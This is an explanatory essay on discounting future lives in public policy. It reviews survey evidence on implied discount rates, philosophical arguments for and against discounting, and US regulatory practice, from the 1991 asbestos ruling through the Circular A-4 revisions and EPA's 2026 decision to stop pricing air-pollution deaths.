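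Law and colleagues also ran experiments that varied how certain a benefit to future people seemed. They concluded that doubt about the benefit reduces people's concern for future people, rather than low concern leading them to invent doubts as a justification. If they are right, the telephone polls would have found lower discount rates if the interviewers had persuaded people that the later programme would work. It is impossible to tell how much lower, because people's answers were insensitive to the numbers.

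### Choosing an answer and supplying one

In a matching question, respondents fill in the number that would make two options equally good. Frederick and others have found lower discount rates with matching than with choice. One suggested explanation is that choosing between sooner and later draws people's attention to the delay, which makes them want the earlier option, whereas people who have to produce a number concentrate on the amounts.

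Matching has its own problems, as experiments with money show. Shane Frederick and Daniel Read asked people what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median was $50. The two questions differ only in which amount is left blank, but by the formula for the implied discount rate, the answers come to 15.4 and 2.3 per cent a year.

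People also fall back on simple rules. When asked how much in n years is as good as $100 today, they very commonly answer $100 multiplied by n. A respondent who applied this rule to lives would want 2,500 saved in 25 years, or 10,000 in 100 years, in place of 100 now. These answers imply annual discount rates of 12.9 and 4.6 per cent. The rate falls steeply with the horizon, as in hyperbolic discounting, but the respondent has only multiplied and may have no opinion about how fast concern for future people should decline.

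Two studies of ill health show that the method also affects how people's discount rates for their own health compare with their rates for other people's. In *Do people value their own future health differently from others' future health?* (1999), respondents stated the longest period of later illness they would accept in return for delaying its onset. Half answered about their own health and half about other people's, and the median implied rates were almost the same, at 6.1 and 6.2 per cent a year. In *Estimating time preferences for health using discrete choice experiments* (2001), respondents to a British postal survey chose between fixed options. The median rates were 5.5 to 9.1 per cent for their own health and 7.8 to 14.7 per cent for other people's, and they also differed between versions of the questionnaire.

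The matching evidence suggests that people are as patient for others as for themselves, while the choice evidence suggests that they are less patient for others. A survey using only one of these methods would have appeared to settle whether people treat their own future differently from other people's, a distinction Frederick draws. Another problem with the postal survey is that a large share of respondents seemed to decide on a single feature of the options, whatever the others were. The people in Washington who would not give up present lives for any number of future ones behaved similarly. Because these rates are for illness rather than death, they cannot simply be applied to lives.

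### The kind of programme

People respond to more than dates and numbers. Cropper and Subramanian (1995), in *Public choices between lifesaving programs*, asked a random sample of 1,000 American adults to choose between environmental and public health programmes. One choice was between controlling industrial pollution and providing a pneumonia vaccine. Another was between removing radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, and banning smoking at work.

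Both the qualities of the risks and the number of lives saved affected people's choices. For the median respondent, a proportionally smaller change in lives saved could make up for a change in most of the other features. But a sizable minority seemed to choose without regard to how many lives each programme would save, and no discount rate can describe people who choose that way.

Describing a life-saving programme in a survey can distract people from the numbers, as the mention of incineration did in the early trials by Cropper and colleagues. Without a description, respondents have to imagine a programme, and they may imagine one that is more likely to work now than in 50 years. A vaccine, a sea wall and a waste site could each produce a different implied discount rate over the same time horizon.

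### How far ahead concern should reach

More recently, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues asked how many future generations ought to count. Their paper, *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (2025), reports five studies with 3,876 Americans. The title refers to a principle associated with the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, that decisions should take account of the seventh generation to come. In one study, 603 people said how many future generations, of 25 years each, we should consider when making collective decisions.

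About a fifth of respondents had a high concern for future people that did not decline with distance in time. This group gave an average of 19 generations, and everyone else gave 9. When another 593 people answered the same question but about government decisions, the averages for the two groups were 14 and 8.

An average of nine generations, or 225 years, seems hard to reconcile with a public that counts saving 45 lives in a century as no better than saving one now. The typical answer was probably lower, because the answers varied so much that a few very large numbers must have pulled the average up. The question also began by telling respondents that most people share an obligation to protect the world for future generations, and few people would answer zero after reading that. Most importantly, keeping a generation in mind doesn't require giving anything up. A person can sincerely want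 the government to consider people in 2250 and still choose to save 100 lives today over 4,000 in 2050.

People favored the present more when giving concern to one generation meant taking it from another. In one of the studies, participants divided 100 points of moral concern between the present generation and future ones, and on average they gave the present more than half. In another, they could give every generation up to three points without taking any from the others. The impartial minority then kept all 50 generations on the list above the outermost fringe of concern, while the other participants kept the first seven future generations above it.

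A short exercise also changed these answers. Some participants imagined clearing up broken glass they had dropped on a hiking trail, then wrote about arguments that future people matter and that our decisions affect them. Their concern extended about 1,000 years ahead, compared with 250 among people who had not done the exercise. Attitudes that shift this far after a few minutes' reflection are a poor basis for a fixed discount rate, though the study did not test how long the effect lasts.

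Studies with real stakes have not settled the matter either. Law and colleagues cite economic games, played for money, in which people prefer a smaller benefit for their own group to a larger one for later groups. The "generations" in these games are successive rounds of play, so they aren't separated by 25 years. The researchers also cite evidence that the impartial minority gives more to charities concerned with the future. Both findings suggest that people's survey answers are related to how they act. But neither involves choosing between saving some number of lives now and some number later, and a survey can only pose that choice hypothetically.

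### Is there a human rate?

Some of the earlier polls' findings still hold despite these results. Respondents did prefer lives saved now, and within the one wording they reacted sensibly to larger numbers and longer delays. Graham and colleagues describe the same preference in other surveys with two dates, including one published in 1996 by Magnus Johannesson and Per-Olov Johansson. In that survey, as in work by John Cairns and Marjon van der Pol, older people and people in poorer health gave less importance to saving lives in the future.

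These answers do not support a general claim that the public values future people less. *Discounting Beyond Death*, a study of how people would distribute welfare between generations, cites Frederick's paper and a second paper by Johannesson and Johansson, from 1997, as work that does not always support the American results. The title of the 1997 paper includes the question of whether there is a framing effect, meaning a change in answers that comes from the presentation alone.

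Some of the differences between countries may also come from how far ahead the question looks. Poulos and Whittington found high rates in six poorer countries, but they asked about lives saved 2 to 10 years ahead, according to *Explaining environmental health behaviors*, a study of discount rates in rural India. Implied rates are high at short horizons everywhere, so a fair comparison would use the American figures for 5 and 10 years, not those for 25 or 100.

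The table compares the results. The rates for Law and colleagues are calculated from their average switching points. Where two rates are listed, the second comes from the reversed question.

| Study | Type of question | Horizon | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues | Choice between lives now and more lives later | 5 to 100 years | 16.8% falling to 3.8% |
| Alberini, Tonin and Turvani | The same, in Italy | 10 years; 40 or more | 16%; under 4% |
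| Poulos and Whittington | Lives now or later, in six poorer countries | 2 to 10 years | Much higher than in the US and Western Europe |
| Frederick (2003), 300 lives | All in one generation, or equal shares in three | Generations, no dates | Not positive for 80% of respondents |
| Graham and colleagues | Three ways to divide 6 million lives | Generations, no dates | Positive for only 13% or 23% |
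| Law and colleagues, one for one | One life now or one later, with stated odds | 100 years | 0.16%; 0.31% |
| Law and colleagues, ten for one | One life now or ten later, with stated odds | 100 years | 2.3%; 2.5% |
| *Do people value their own future health differently from others' future health?* | Matching periods of illness | Stated delay in onset | 6.1% for self, 6.2% for others |
| *Estimating time preferences for health using discrete choice experiments* | Choice between periods of illness | Several delays | 5.5–9.1% for self, 7.8–14.7% for others |

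The table gives no single human discount rate to use as a benchmark. Even at 100 years alone, the rates for lives range from 0.16 to 3.8 per cent. A life saved in a century counts for 85 per cent of a life saved now at the lowest rate and about 2 per cent at the highest. Averaging the studies would not help, because the result would depend on how many of them used each kind of question.

A comparison can still use the answers to one particular question. For the choice between two dates, the telephone polls are the best source, because they covered five horizons in similar words and more than 2,000 people gave usable answers. Their medians are a benchmark for how Americans responded to that choice in 1990 and 1991. The British survey is a better source on whether people would treat generations fairly, and no constant discount rate would produce its most popular answer.

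## The arguments for and against discounting lives in public decisions

Economists who favour discounting lives saved in the future have rarely based their case on public preferences. Hardly anyone objects when a health agency discounts future costs, and in their best-known arguments these economists try to show that an agency that does this must also discount lives at the same rate. Most philosophers who have written on the subject reject that conclusion, though some would accept a small discount for other reasons.

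Much of this debate is about years of life, which health economists count in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one.

### Identical programmes at different dates

In *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* (1977), Milton Weinstein and William Stason proposed ranking treatments by their net cost per unit of health gained, and argued that costs and health need the same discount rate. In *Discounting in Economic Evaluations* (2018), Attema, Brouwer and Claxton restate the argument for a common rate using two programmes that are identical except for their timing. The argument assumes that an agency discounts costs and that it should give both programmes the same priority.

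Suppose the first programme spends $70,000 and gains one QALY this year, while the second does the same 40 years from now. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the later $70,000 is worth only about $10,000 today. If the later QALY still counts in full, the second programme buys the same health for a seventh of the price. To treat the programmes as equally good value, the agency has to discount the later QALY at 5 per cent too, which reduces it to a seventh.

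Someone who counts all lives equally has little reason to grant the second premise, because they would think the later programme is better. It gains the same health and leaves the money free for 40 years. In *Time discounting wonkery*, a blog post on health economics, AF complains that the argument amounts to a willingness to give up $70,000 today for $70,000 in 40 years. The argument assumes much of what it sets out to prove, because if the two QALYs are worth the same, the programmes can be equal only if the two payments are also worth the same.

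It also assumes that a QALY will be worth the same amount of money in 40 years. Attema and colleagues think this unlikely, and follow the economists Hugh Gravelle and Dave Smith, who argue that people will pay more for health as their incomes rise. An agency can allow for this by using a lower rate for health:

rate for health = rate for costs − yearly growth in the value of health

If costs are discounted at 5 per cent and the value of health grows at 2 per cent, health is discounted at 3 per cent. A QALY in 40 years then counts for a little under a third of one today, instead of the seventh it would count for at 5 per cent. If the agency's analysts already put a higher price on later QALYs, the agency should not lower the discount rate as well, because that would count the same growth twice.

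### The programme that always gets better with delay

Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, considered an agency that can choose when to spend its money. Suppose it has $10 million, saving a life costs $1 million, and investments earn 5 per cent a year. It can save 10 lives now, or invest the money for a year and save 10.5 lives with the resulting $10.5 million. The table extends the example and shows how much the later lives count at two discount rates.

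| Years of waiting | Lives saved | Counted at 3% | Counted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 12.1 | 10 |
| 50 | 114.7 | 26.2 | 10 |

An agency that counts all lives equally, or discounts them at 3 per cent, will always prefer to wait another year. Because it faces the same choice every year, it would never save anyone. The reason to wait disappears only if the agency discounts lives at 5 per cent or more.

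Keeler and Cretin specified that the ability to save lives must not diminish too quickly over time. If the cost of saving a life also rises by 5 per cent a year, next year's $10.5 million saves the same 10 lives and waiting gains nothing. Greaves, in *Discounting future health*, gives a reason to expect a similar rise. The paradox requires a treatment that is worth funding today but that nobody will fund later unless today's agency saves up for it. Yet a positive discount rate for money normally goes with a richer future, and a richer health service would pay for that treatment anyway. The savings would then fund other treatments, which cost more per life saved. In the example, $10 million grows to nearly $20 million in 14 years. If the health service is by then already buying everything that saves a life for under $2 million, the extra money saves about 10 lives, the same as today.

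Many agencies cannot save money for later years in any case. A health service that receives a fixed sum each year, for example, has to spend it or lose it. *Budget allocation and the revealed social rate of time preference for health* derives the discount rate for health from how fast the cost of an additional unit of health is changing and the rate at which the authority above the agency can save or borrow between periods. Attema and colleagues add that nobody has seen endless postponement in practice, even in countries that discounted health at a lower rate than costs, though they concede that this doesn't refute the theory.

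Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *To Discount or Not to Discount?*, object to the idea behind the paradox. The return on investments affects what an agency can afford, whereas a discount rate expresses its aims. The two are equal only once the agency has divided its resources between present and future as well as it can. Until then, a 5 per cent return gives a planner who cares equally about both a reason to save more, but no reason to care less about the people who will benefit. Equal concern does not justify waiting for ever either, because that plan saves nobody and is therefore the worst one available to an agency that counts every life in full. The table does show that such an agency may have no best date to stop waiting if the cost of saving a life never rises.

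A related puzzle concerns eradicating a disease. Without eradication, the disease keeps killing people every year indefinitely, so the undiscounted benefit of ending it is infinite. An agency that added up lives without discounting would put its whole budget into eradication, even if success were unlikely and patients were dying untreated in the meantime. Christopher Murray and Arnab Acharya, who helped design the Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide estimate of health lost to illness and early death, once called this the only strong argument for discounting. Later editions of the study still dropped discounting. The stated reason was that fairness to today's patients is a separate concern and a discount rate is the wrong way to express it. As Greaves notes, the puzzle would at most rule out a rate of zero, so it does not support using the same rate for lives as for money.

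### Discounting what people would pay

Some defenders of discounting agree that nobody should discount lives. They say an agency is instead discounting the money people would pay for a smaller risk of dying. They argue that a safety measure is worth what the people it protects would pay for it, and that a later payment is worth less today because a smaller sum invested now can grow into it. They conclude that the agency should discount the payment.

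Discounting works well when a hazard causes death years after exposure. Suppose a worker would pay $700 at age 60 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying that year, and the risk comes from something breathed in at 40. At 5 per cent interest, $264 set aside at 40 grows to $700 by 60, so a regulator who makes the worker pay $700 at 40 charges more than the protection is worth to the worker. Cropper and Portney derive this result from a model of how people spread their spending over a lifetime. In the model, the right discount rate is the rate at which the worker would trade spending now for spending later. This is the market rate for someone who can save freely, and it may be higher for someone who wants to borrow but can't.

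Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, attacked the practice in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998). She examined a widely quoted table of federal regulations, some of which appeared to cost many millions or billions of dollars per life saved, and traced much of the apparent cost to discounting future lives at 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a death prevented in 40 years counts as one forty-fifth of a death. A rule that costs $2 million per death prevented then appears to cost $90 million per death, and a reader who doesn't know about the discounting will think the rule absurd.

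Heinzerling also objected that economists describe the benefit inconsistently. When they put a price on a statistical life, they say they are pricing a risk. The risk falls as soon as the exposure stops, but they discount as if the benefit arrived only on the date of the death. The model accounts for part of the immediate benefit, because the worker gains a better chance at 40 of living past 60, and $264 is what that chance is worth at 40. It leaves out the relief of not having to worry about cancer for 20 years, which begins at once and needs no discounting.

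### People who are not yet born

Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, accepted discounting for latency, the delay between exposure to a hazard and the resulting death, in a 1999 article on human lives in cost-benefit analysis. He denied that the argument carries over to later generations. Revesz and Shahabian (2011) develop the point in *Climate Change and Future Generations*. They argue that when a worker saves money at 40 to spend at 60, the choice shows how she trades her own spending at one date against her own spending at another, but not how much one group of people may take from another.

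Cropper and Portney had defended discounting across generations on a different basis, under three conditions: money can compensate people for a higher risk of death, the resources have other uses, and investment earns a positive return. Suppose a safer waste store costs $1 million today and would prevent one death in a century. If the $1 million were invested at 5 per cent a year instead, it would grow to about $131 million over that time. If people then valued preventing the death at $10 million, they would prefer the fund. The planner can therefore discount the money while caring about future people as much as people alive today.

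The example depends on somebody setting up the fund and nobody spending it for a hundred years. Cropper and Portney admit that the institutions to guarantee this may not exist. Without them, the present generation keeps the $1 million and the later one gets the death. Revesz and Shahabian add that money may not be able to replace what is lost, especially when the damage is irreversible, and that preventing it may cost more the longer people wait. They also show how far compounding can go over such periods. A 3 per cent rate reduces $10 million in 500 years to $3.81 today. (The draft of their article prints 38 cents, apparently in error.)

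None of these arguments from money applies directly to the survey question, because its two programmes cost the same. Cropper and Portney note that policymakers do not need to price lives or discount them if they have a fixed budget that can only be used to save lives and all costs fall today. They only need to decide how much a later life counts. A respondent who chooses to save 100 lives now over 200 in 25 years cannot justify this by the return on investments, because neither programme leaves any money to invest.

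### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually build a discount rate for public projects from a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published on optimal saving in 1928. It can be written as

r = p + ηg

where r is the discount rate for consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, and p is the rate of pure time preference. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With growth of 2 per cent, an η of 1.5 and no pure time preference, r is 3 per cent. People 35 years from now would be twice as rich, and an extra dollar would do them about 35 per cent as much good as it does us.

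The growth term is a good reason to discount future rice or concrete, but it is much harder to apply to lives. Greaves points out that a QALY represents roughly the same gain in well-being whoever receives it, because economists derive the QALY scale largely from people's own choices between states of health.

The algebra gives the same result. Suppose a year of life does a rich person as much good as it does a poor person. The good that a dollar does falls by ηg each year, so the number of dollars needed to do as much good as a year of life rises at the same rate. Subtracting this growth from r, as Gravelle and Smith recommend, leaves only p.

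A year of life may even be worth more to richer people, since they can do more with it. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider a measure of well-being that multiplies the length of a life by how good each year is, given the person's living standard. If living standards keep rising, adding up well-being on this measure gives a negative discount rate for health, so future years of life count for more than present ones. Giving priority to people who are worse off raises the rate, because those people live now. Fleurbaey and Zuber favour a rate that is positive but very low, and think the Global Burden of Disease study probably did well to cut its rate from 3 per cent to zero.

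The usual reason for discounting, priority for the worse off, applies only if the people who benefit are richer than the people who pay, and a single growth rate doesn't show whether they are. Revesz and Shahabian expect rich countries to bear most of the cost of limiting climate change, while many of the people it protects will live in poor countries. If those people are still poorer in 2100 than today's taxpayers in rich countries, priority for the worse off is a reason to give their gains extra weight.

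### Whether time itself can matter

The remaining reason to discount is pure time preference, which Ramsey called "ethically indefensible" and attributed to a weak imagination. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit examined the usual reasons for discounting and argued that none of them was a reason to discount for time itself. Parfit had earlier pointed out that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

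One reason given for discounting future lives is that predictions about the distant future are less likely to come true. Cowen and Parfit agreed that a planner should give less weight to unlikely benefits. But the chance of error doesn't grow by the same percentage every year for every project, so the planner should estimate it in each case. Calling this a discount for time also misstates the reason for it, because a less likely death is just as bad if it happens.

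Greaves accepts that distinction but still recommends a positive rate in practice, because analysts' models seldom allow for the chance that medicine improves or that a hospital closes before it can give follow-up care. Applying a standard discount to all projects is cruder than estimating these effects properly, but better than ignoring them. Greaves's second reason is that healthy people produce more, and what they produce early can be put to use for longer.

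If uncertainty is the reason for discounting, analysts should also change how they discount a death today. They discount each lost year from the date when the person would have lived it, so at 5 per cent someone who dies now and loses 60 years of healthy life loses only 19 discounted years. Medical progress can't bring that person back in year 40, so uncertainty about it gives no reason to count year 40 for less. Greaves would discount only up to the date of death, apart from a small allowance for the chance that everyone would have died before those later years anyway. The economist Nicholas Stern, in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, put the chance of human extinction at 0.1 per cent a year for this purpose. At that rate, saving 100 lives now is as good as saving about 103 in 25 years. In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Kian Mintz-Woo defends a similar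 kind of discount for outcomes that a planner's model leaves out, and expects it to be lower than the rates economists infer from people's behaviour.

In reply to the opportunity cost argument, Cowen and Parfit said that only some benefits can be reinvested. If an airport destroys beautiful countryside, the people who would have enjoyed it in 20 years lose as much as those who would have enjoyed it next year, and neither group could have invested that enjoyment. Money can be reinvested, but the planner should then count what the money would earn and check whether the people harmed will ever receive it. The same reply applies to the waste store and its imaginary fund.

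They took the appeal to family ties more seriously, but answered that a discount for kinship should stop growing at some point, because we owe something even to complete strangers. They also doubted that it covers grave harms. A government may spend more on its own citizens' comfort than on foreigners', but it may not treat deaths from its nuclear tests as less serious when the victims live abroad. Greaves adds that we don't usually allow public officials the partiality we allow parents, though present taxpayers might claim some priority because they paid for the budget. Even if officials may favour people already alive, that is no reason to favour those people's health this year over their health in 40 years.

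Another argument for discounting is that without pure time preference, people today would have to make enormous sacrifices. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that they might have to save two-thirds of their income for descendants who would be richer anyway. Cowen and Parfit preferred to set a direct limit on how much any generation has to give up. A discount rate is a poor substitute for such a limit because it also gives less weight to distant harms that would cost very little to prevent.

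### Recent defences of nearness

A few philosophers have tried to find new grounds for discounting future lives, and Lloyd (2021) lists several of these attempts in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*. Andreas Mogensen argues that the world community has stronger duties to its closer kin than to remote descendants. Avner de-Shalit argues that people nearer in time are more likely to belong to our moral community. In both arguments, time matters only as a proxy for kinship or membership in a moral community.

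Lloyd goes further and argues that nearness in time always strengthens the duty to save. His example is a woman trapped for life in a military bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. The first will kill all 5,000 people in one town in five days, and the second will kill all 6,000 people in another town in 70 years. Many of the people he asked said she should stop the first. He suggests stipulating that little will change in 70 years, so that the two towns are equally easy to picture and Ramsey's complaint about weak imagination loses much of its force.

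The usual objection to discounting future lives is that discriminating by date of birth is as arbitrary as discriminating by race or sex. Lloyd replies that many philosophers already accept stronger duties to family, friends and fellow citizens, and that nearness in time could also justify stronger duties. This comparison supports discounting in public decisions only if such duties apply to officials choosing between strangers.

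Even if Lloyd is right, the bunker example supports very little discounting. Choosing to save 5,000 people now rather than 6,000 in 70 years requires a discount rate of only about 0.26 per cent a year. Lloyd also holds that the weight of a future life must level off above zero, which answers one of Cowen and Parfit's objections. If it levelled off at half the weight of a present life, for example, it would be right to save 100 people now rather than 150 in a century, but wrong to save 100 now rather than 4,450 in a century. The median Maryland respondent was undecided on that second choice.

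### What survey answers can decide

Both sides have cited surveys. Critics of discounting often point to the four-fifths of Frederick's respondents who preferred to spread 300 lives equally over three generations, and to the 64 per cent who said a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad. Lloyd replies that two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent one of them, and that people who prefer equal shares can still give some extra weight to nearer lives. He also cites answers in the same survey that favour the present. The median respondent said a programme would have to save 324 lives 100 years from now to match saving 100 this year, which implies an annual discount rate of 1.2 per cent. In another question, 54 per cent preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 later, although the second plan saves ten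 more people.

Other questions yield far lower rates. Cropper and Portney describe a study by Ola Svenson and Gunnar Karlsson, who asked 108 Stockholm students to rate how serious a leak of spent nuclear fuel would be at various dates, on a scale where a leak in 2100 scored 10. About 30 per cent gave every date a 10. The rest gave a leak in the year 10,000 an average of 5, which implies a discount rate of about 0.009 per cent a year.

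Even if the surveys agreed, they would show only what people prefer, while the dispute is about what a government may do. In a 1996 report for the UN's climate panel, Arrow and his co-authors distinguished a "prescriptive" approach, based on how we ought to value effects on later generations, from a "descriptive" one, based on the trade-offs people make. A democratic government has some reason to follow its voters, but Cowen and Parfit replied that this concerns whether officials should overrule the public, not whether the public is right. People not yet born also have the most to lose from a high discount rate, and they cannot vote or be surveyed.

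The case for following surveys is stronger when the respondents are the people who will wait, as they are with latency. Greaves doubts even this, because a preference for having one's own health sooner, with nothing else at stake, seems irrational and a public body need not defer to it. But that objection applies only to pure impatience. If workers want safety sooner because they have young children to support, their preference is evidence of how much good each programme would do.

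## The discount rates that governments apply to health benefits

In the United States, the argument over discounting lives began inside the government. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes rules on pollution and toxic substances, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews them before they take effect. In the mid-1980s, OMB opposed EPA's proposed asbestos rules. Resources for the Future's *Discounting Human Life, or the Anatomy of a Moral-Economic Issue* recounts how OMB came to rely on the delay between exposure and illness. Asbestos takes decades to cause cancer, so lower exposure today would save lives only twenty or thirty years later, and OMB wanted those lives discounted. The public heard little about the issue until OMB made a similar demand over an arsenic standard.

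The demand mattered because, until 1992, OMB told agencies to discount the costs and benefits of most federal programmes at a high rate, 10 per cent a year. Heinzerling later blamed this rate for making some regulations look absurdly expensive.

### The asbestos case

In 1989, EPA issued a final rule banning almost all asbestos products in three stages, from 1990 to 1996. The agency estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 with discounting. Manufacturers and others sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court sent the rule back to the agency.

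The Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) shows that EPA did the calculation in two ways. In one it discounted only the costs, and in the other it also discounted the lives saved, at 3 per cent a year. The judges accepted that rate because real (after-inflation) interest rates had historically been between 2 and 4 per cent. Resources for the Future's 1992 article on its surveys, however, describes EPA as having simply added up the lives, regardless of when they would be saved.

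The judges assessed the rule using the version of the analysis that discounted lives. They acknowledged that commentators disagreed about discounting lives at all, but thought that discounting only the costs would skew the result. They reasoned that EPA had to discount costs because a cost that falls soon does more harm than one a company can postpone, and that it therefore had to discount benefits too, to keep "an apples-to-apples comparison". This is the consistency argument that economists make for discounting costs and benefits at the same rate. The judges adopted it without considering whether an agency might discount money and still count every life in full.

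They also objected that EPA had discounted only over the years until a worker was exposed to asbestos, and not over the further years until the worker fell ill. An annual discount rate of 3 per cent reduces 202 lives to 148 if the average delay is about ten and a half years. If the illness came 25 years after exposure, discounting over those years as well would cut the 148 to about 71, so the choice of date could matter more than the decision to discount.

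The judges thought EPA's date would make sense for a poison that kills at once, but not for a substance that takes decades to cause disease. Heinzerling's later argument supports EPA's date, because if the benefit of a safety rule is a lower risk, workers receive it as soon as the exposure stops.

EPA had also left out many of the later deaths by counting only the lives saved up to the year 2000, a period of 13 years, and describing any others as "unquantified benefits". By its figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each. EPA argued that the lives saved after 2000 justified the cost. The judges replied that unquantified benefits could decide a close case but could not justify a cost of any size. They pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work at the time would still be at risk more than thirty years after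 2000. Leaving a death out of the total has the same effect as discounting it at an infinite rate, so on this point the judges were asking EPA to give later lives more weight.

The ban failed mainly because EPA had not worked out what milder rules would achieve and had declined to weigh the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos, some of which also cause cancer. The law required the agency to choose the least burdensome rule that would reduce the risk enough. Resources for the Future listed discounting among the court's reasons, but the judges offered their comments on it as guidance for EPA's next attempt.

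### Circular A-4

Circular A-4 contains OMB's general instructions to agencies. In the 2003 version, OMB told them to calculate the costs and benefits of a major regulation twice, discounting once at 3 per cent a year and once at 7, as the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains. The 3 per cent rate represents how people trade spending now against spending later, and OMB based it on the real return on long-term government debt. The 7 per cent rate represents the return on private investment, on the theory that a company might otherwise have invested the money it spends complying with a rule.

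Suppose a rule would prevent one death 25 years from now, a benefit the agency values at $10 million. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, that benefit is worth $4.8 million today, and at 7 per cent it is worth $1.8 million. If the rule costs $3 million today, its benefit exceeds its cost at the lower rate but not at the higher one. OMB asked agencies to report both results, so officials who favoured the rule and officials who opposed it could each cite a figure.

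The 2003 version also told agencies to discount health effects at the same rate as costs, even when they counted lives or years of life without giving them a monetary value. OMB conceded that a saved life cannot be invested, but argued that an agency could invest the resources it would have spent on saving it. It also cited people's preference for having health sooner and the paradox that, if agencies discounted only costs, a health programme would always look better if it were delayed. Agencies also had to allow for the time between a rule taking effect and people's health improving.

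OMB accepted that rules affecting later generations raised special ethical considerations. For these rules, an agency could add a calculation at a positive rate below 3 per cent, but it also had to show the results at 3 and 7 per cent. The choice of rate matters a great deal for climate rules. For a 2010 rule on car emissions, the government used several estimates of the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. Revesz and Shahabian report that these ranged from $5 to $65, and that the discount rate alone accounted for the difference between $5 and $35.

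Revesz was running the OMB office that reviews regulations when OMB rewrote the circular in 2023. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the April draft proposed a single default rate of 1.7 per cent, and the final version in November raised it to 2 per cent. As in 2003, OMB used the average real return on long-term government debt over about 30 years, but that return had since fallen. In its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget on the proposed draft*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute called this method arbitrary and said it had been just as arbitrary in 2003. The institute, a think tank that opposes much federal regulation, regards a social discount rate as an ethical choice that market returns cannot settle, and many philosophers who want a lower rate would agree.

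OMB also stopped using 7 per cent to represent lost investment. Instead, an agency would first increase any cost or benefit that fell on investment, to reflect what the investment would have earned, and then discount everything at the same rate. Economists call this adjustment a shadow price. Broughel (2023) wanted OMB to drop the draft's 1.7 per cent rate, but thought that this was the correct way to treat investment and that the 7 per cent rate was a mistake. The change is important for lives saved later because a high rate meant to represent lost investment shrinks the value of every distant benefit, including those of rules that displace very little investment.

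For effects far in the future, OMB allowed agencies to use rates that gradually fell below 2 per cent, because future interest rates are uncertain. Revesz and Shahabian write that Cass Sunstein, who ran the same OMB office under President Obama, had gone further and thought an agency that did not consider falling rates "should be legally vulnerable".

OMB issued the 2023 version on 9 November 2023 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*, 2023) and applied it to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to withdraw it and bring back the 2003 version. OMB did so on 12 February in memorandum M-25-15, about six weeks after the 2 per cent rate began to apply to most final rules.

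The 2003 rates have applied to regulatory analysis since then. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, shows no later memorandum on Circular A-4. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that EPA removed a link to the 2023 guidance from COBRA, a program that estimates the health benefits of cleaner air, and told its staff to use a different rate.

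A separate document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending programmes, and OMB updates some of its rates every year. Agencies use the latest rates, from March 2026, for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building. These rates do not apply to regulatory analysis or to benefit-cost analysis of public investment (OMB, 2026). In the memorandum *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, OMB's director, Vought (2025), restored the 1992 version of the circular, which sets a standard rate of 7 per cent for benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

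### Deaths from air pollution

EPA has stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, the pollutants responsible for most deaths from dirty air. It therefore no longer makes the calculation in which a discount rate would matter for these benefits. The agency announced the change in January 2026, in its economic analysis of a rule on gas-burning turbines. Fine particles are specks of soot and other matter small enough to lodge deep in the lungs, and long-term exposure to them can cause early death.

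EPA cited uncertainty as its reason, arguing that its past estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the agency said the change would last while it considered other techniques, and that it would still estimate how much pollution each rule prevents. But readers who know only the tonnes of pollution prevented, and not the deaths, can't compare a rule's benefits with its costs.

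The turbine rule itself was minor. EPA estimated that it would change nitrogen oxide emissions by less than 300 tons a year. But the new policy covers every proposal from the agency's air office, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026). In February 2026 EPA rescinded three 2024 changes to its standards for mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2026) found that the agency had again put no money value on the harm to health.

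EPA rejects the charge that it now ignores deaths. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that leaving out a money value did not mean "not considering or not valuing the human health impact". The agency can indeed weigh deaths without pricing them, as it did with the later asbestos deaths. But the turbine analysis still contains precise figures for money. EPA (2026) put the net savings to industry at $34 million to $87 million with a 3 per cent discount rate, and at $6 million to $27.5 million with 7 per cent. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit objected to a comparison in which an agency discounted costs and counted lives in full. Here the agency discounts the costs and gives no total for the lives at all. (The asbestos ruling concerned a different law, so it does not settle whether EPA may do this.)

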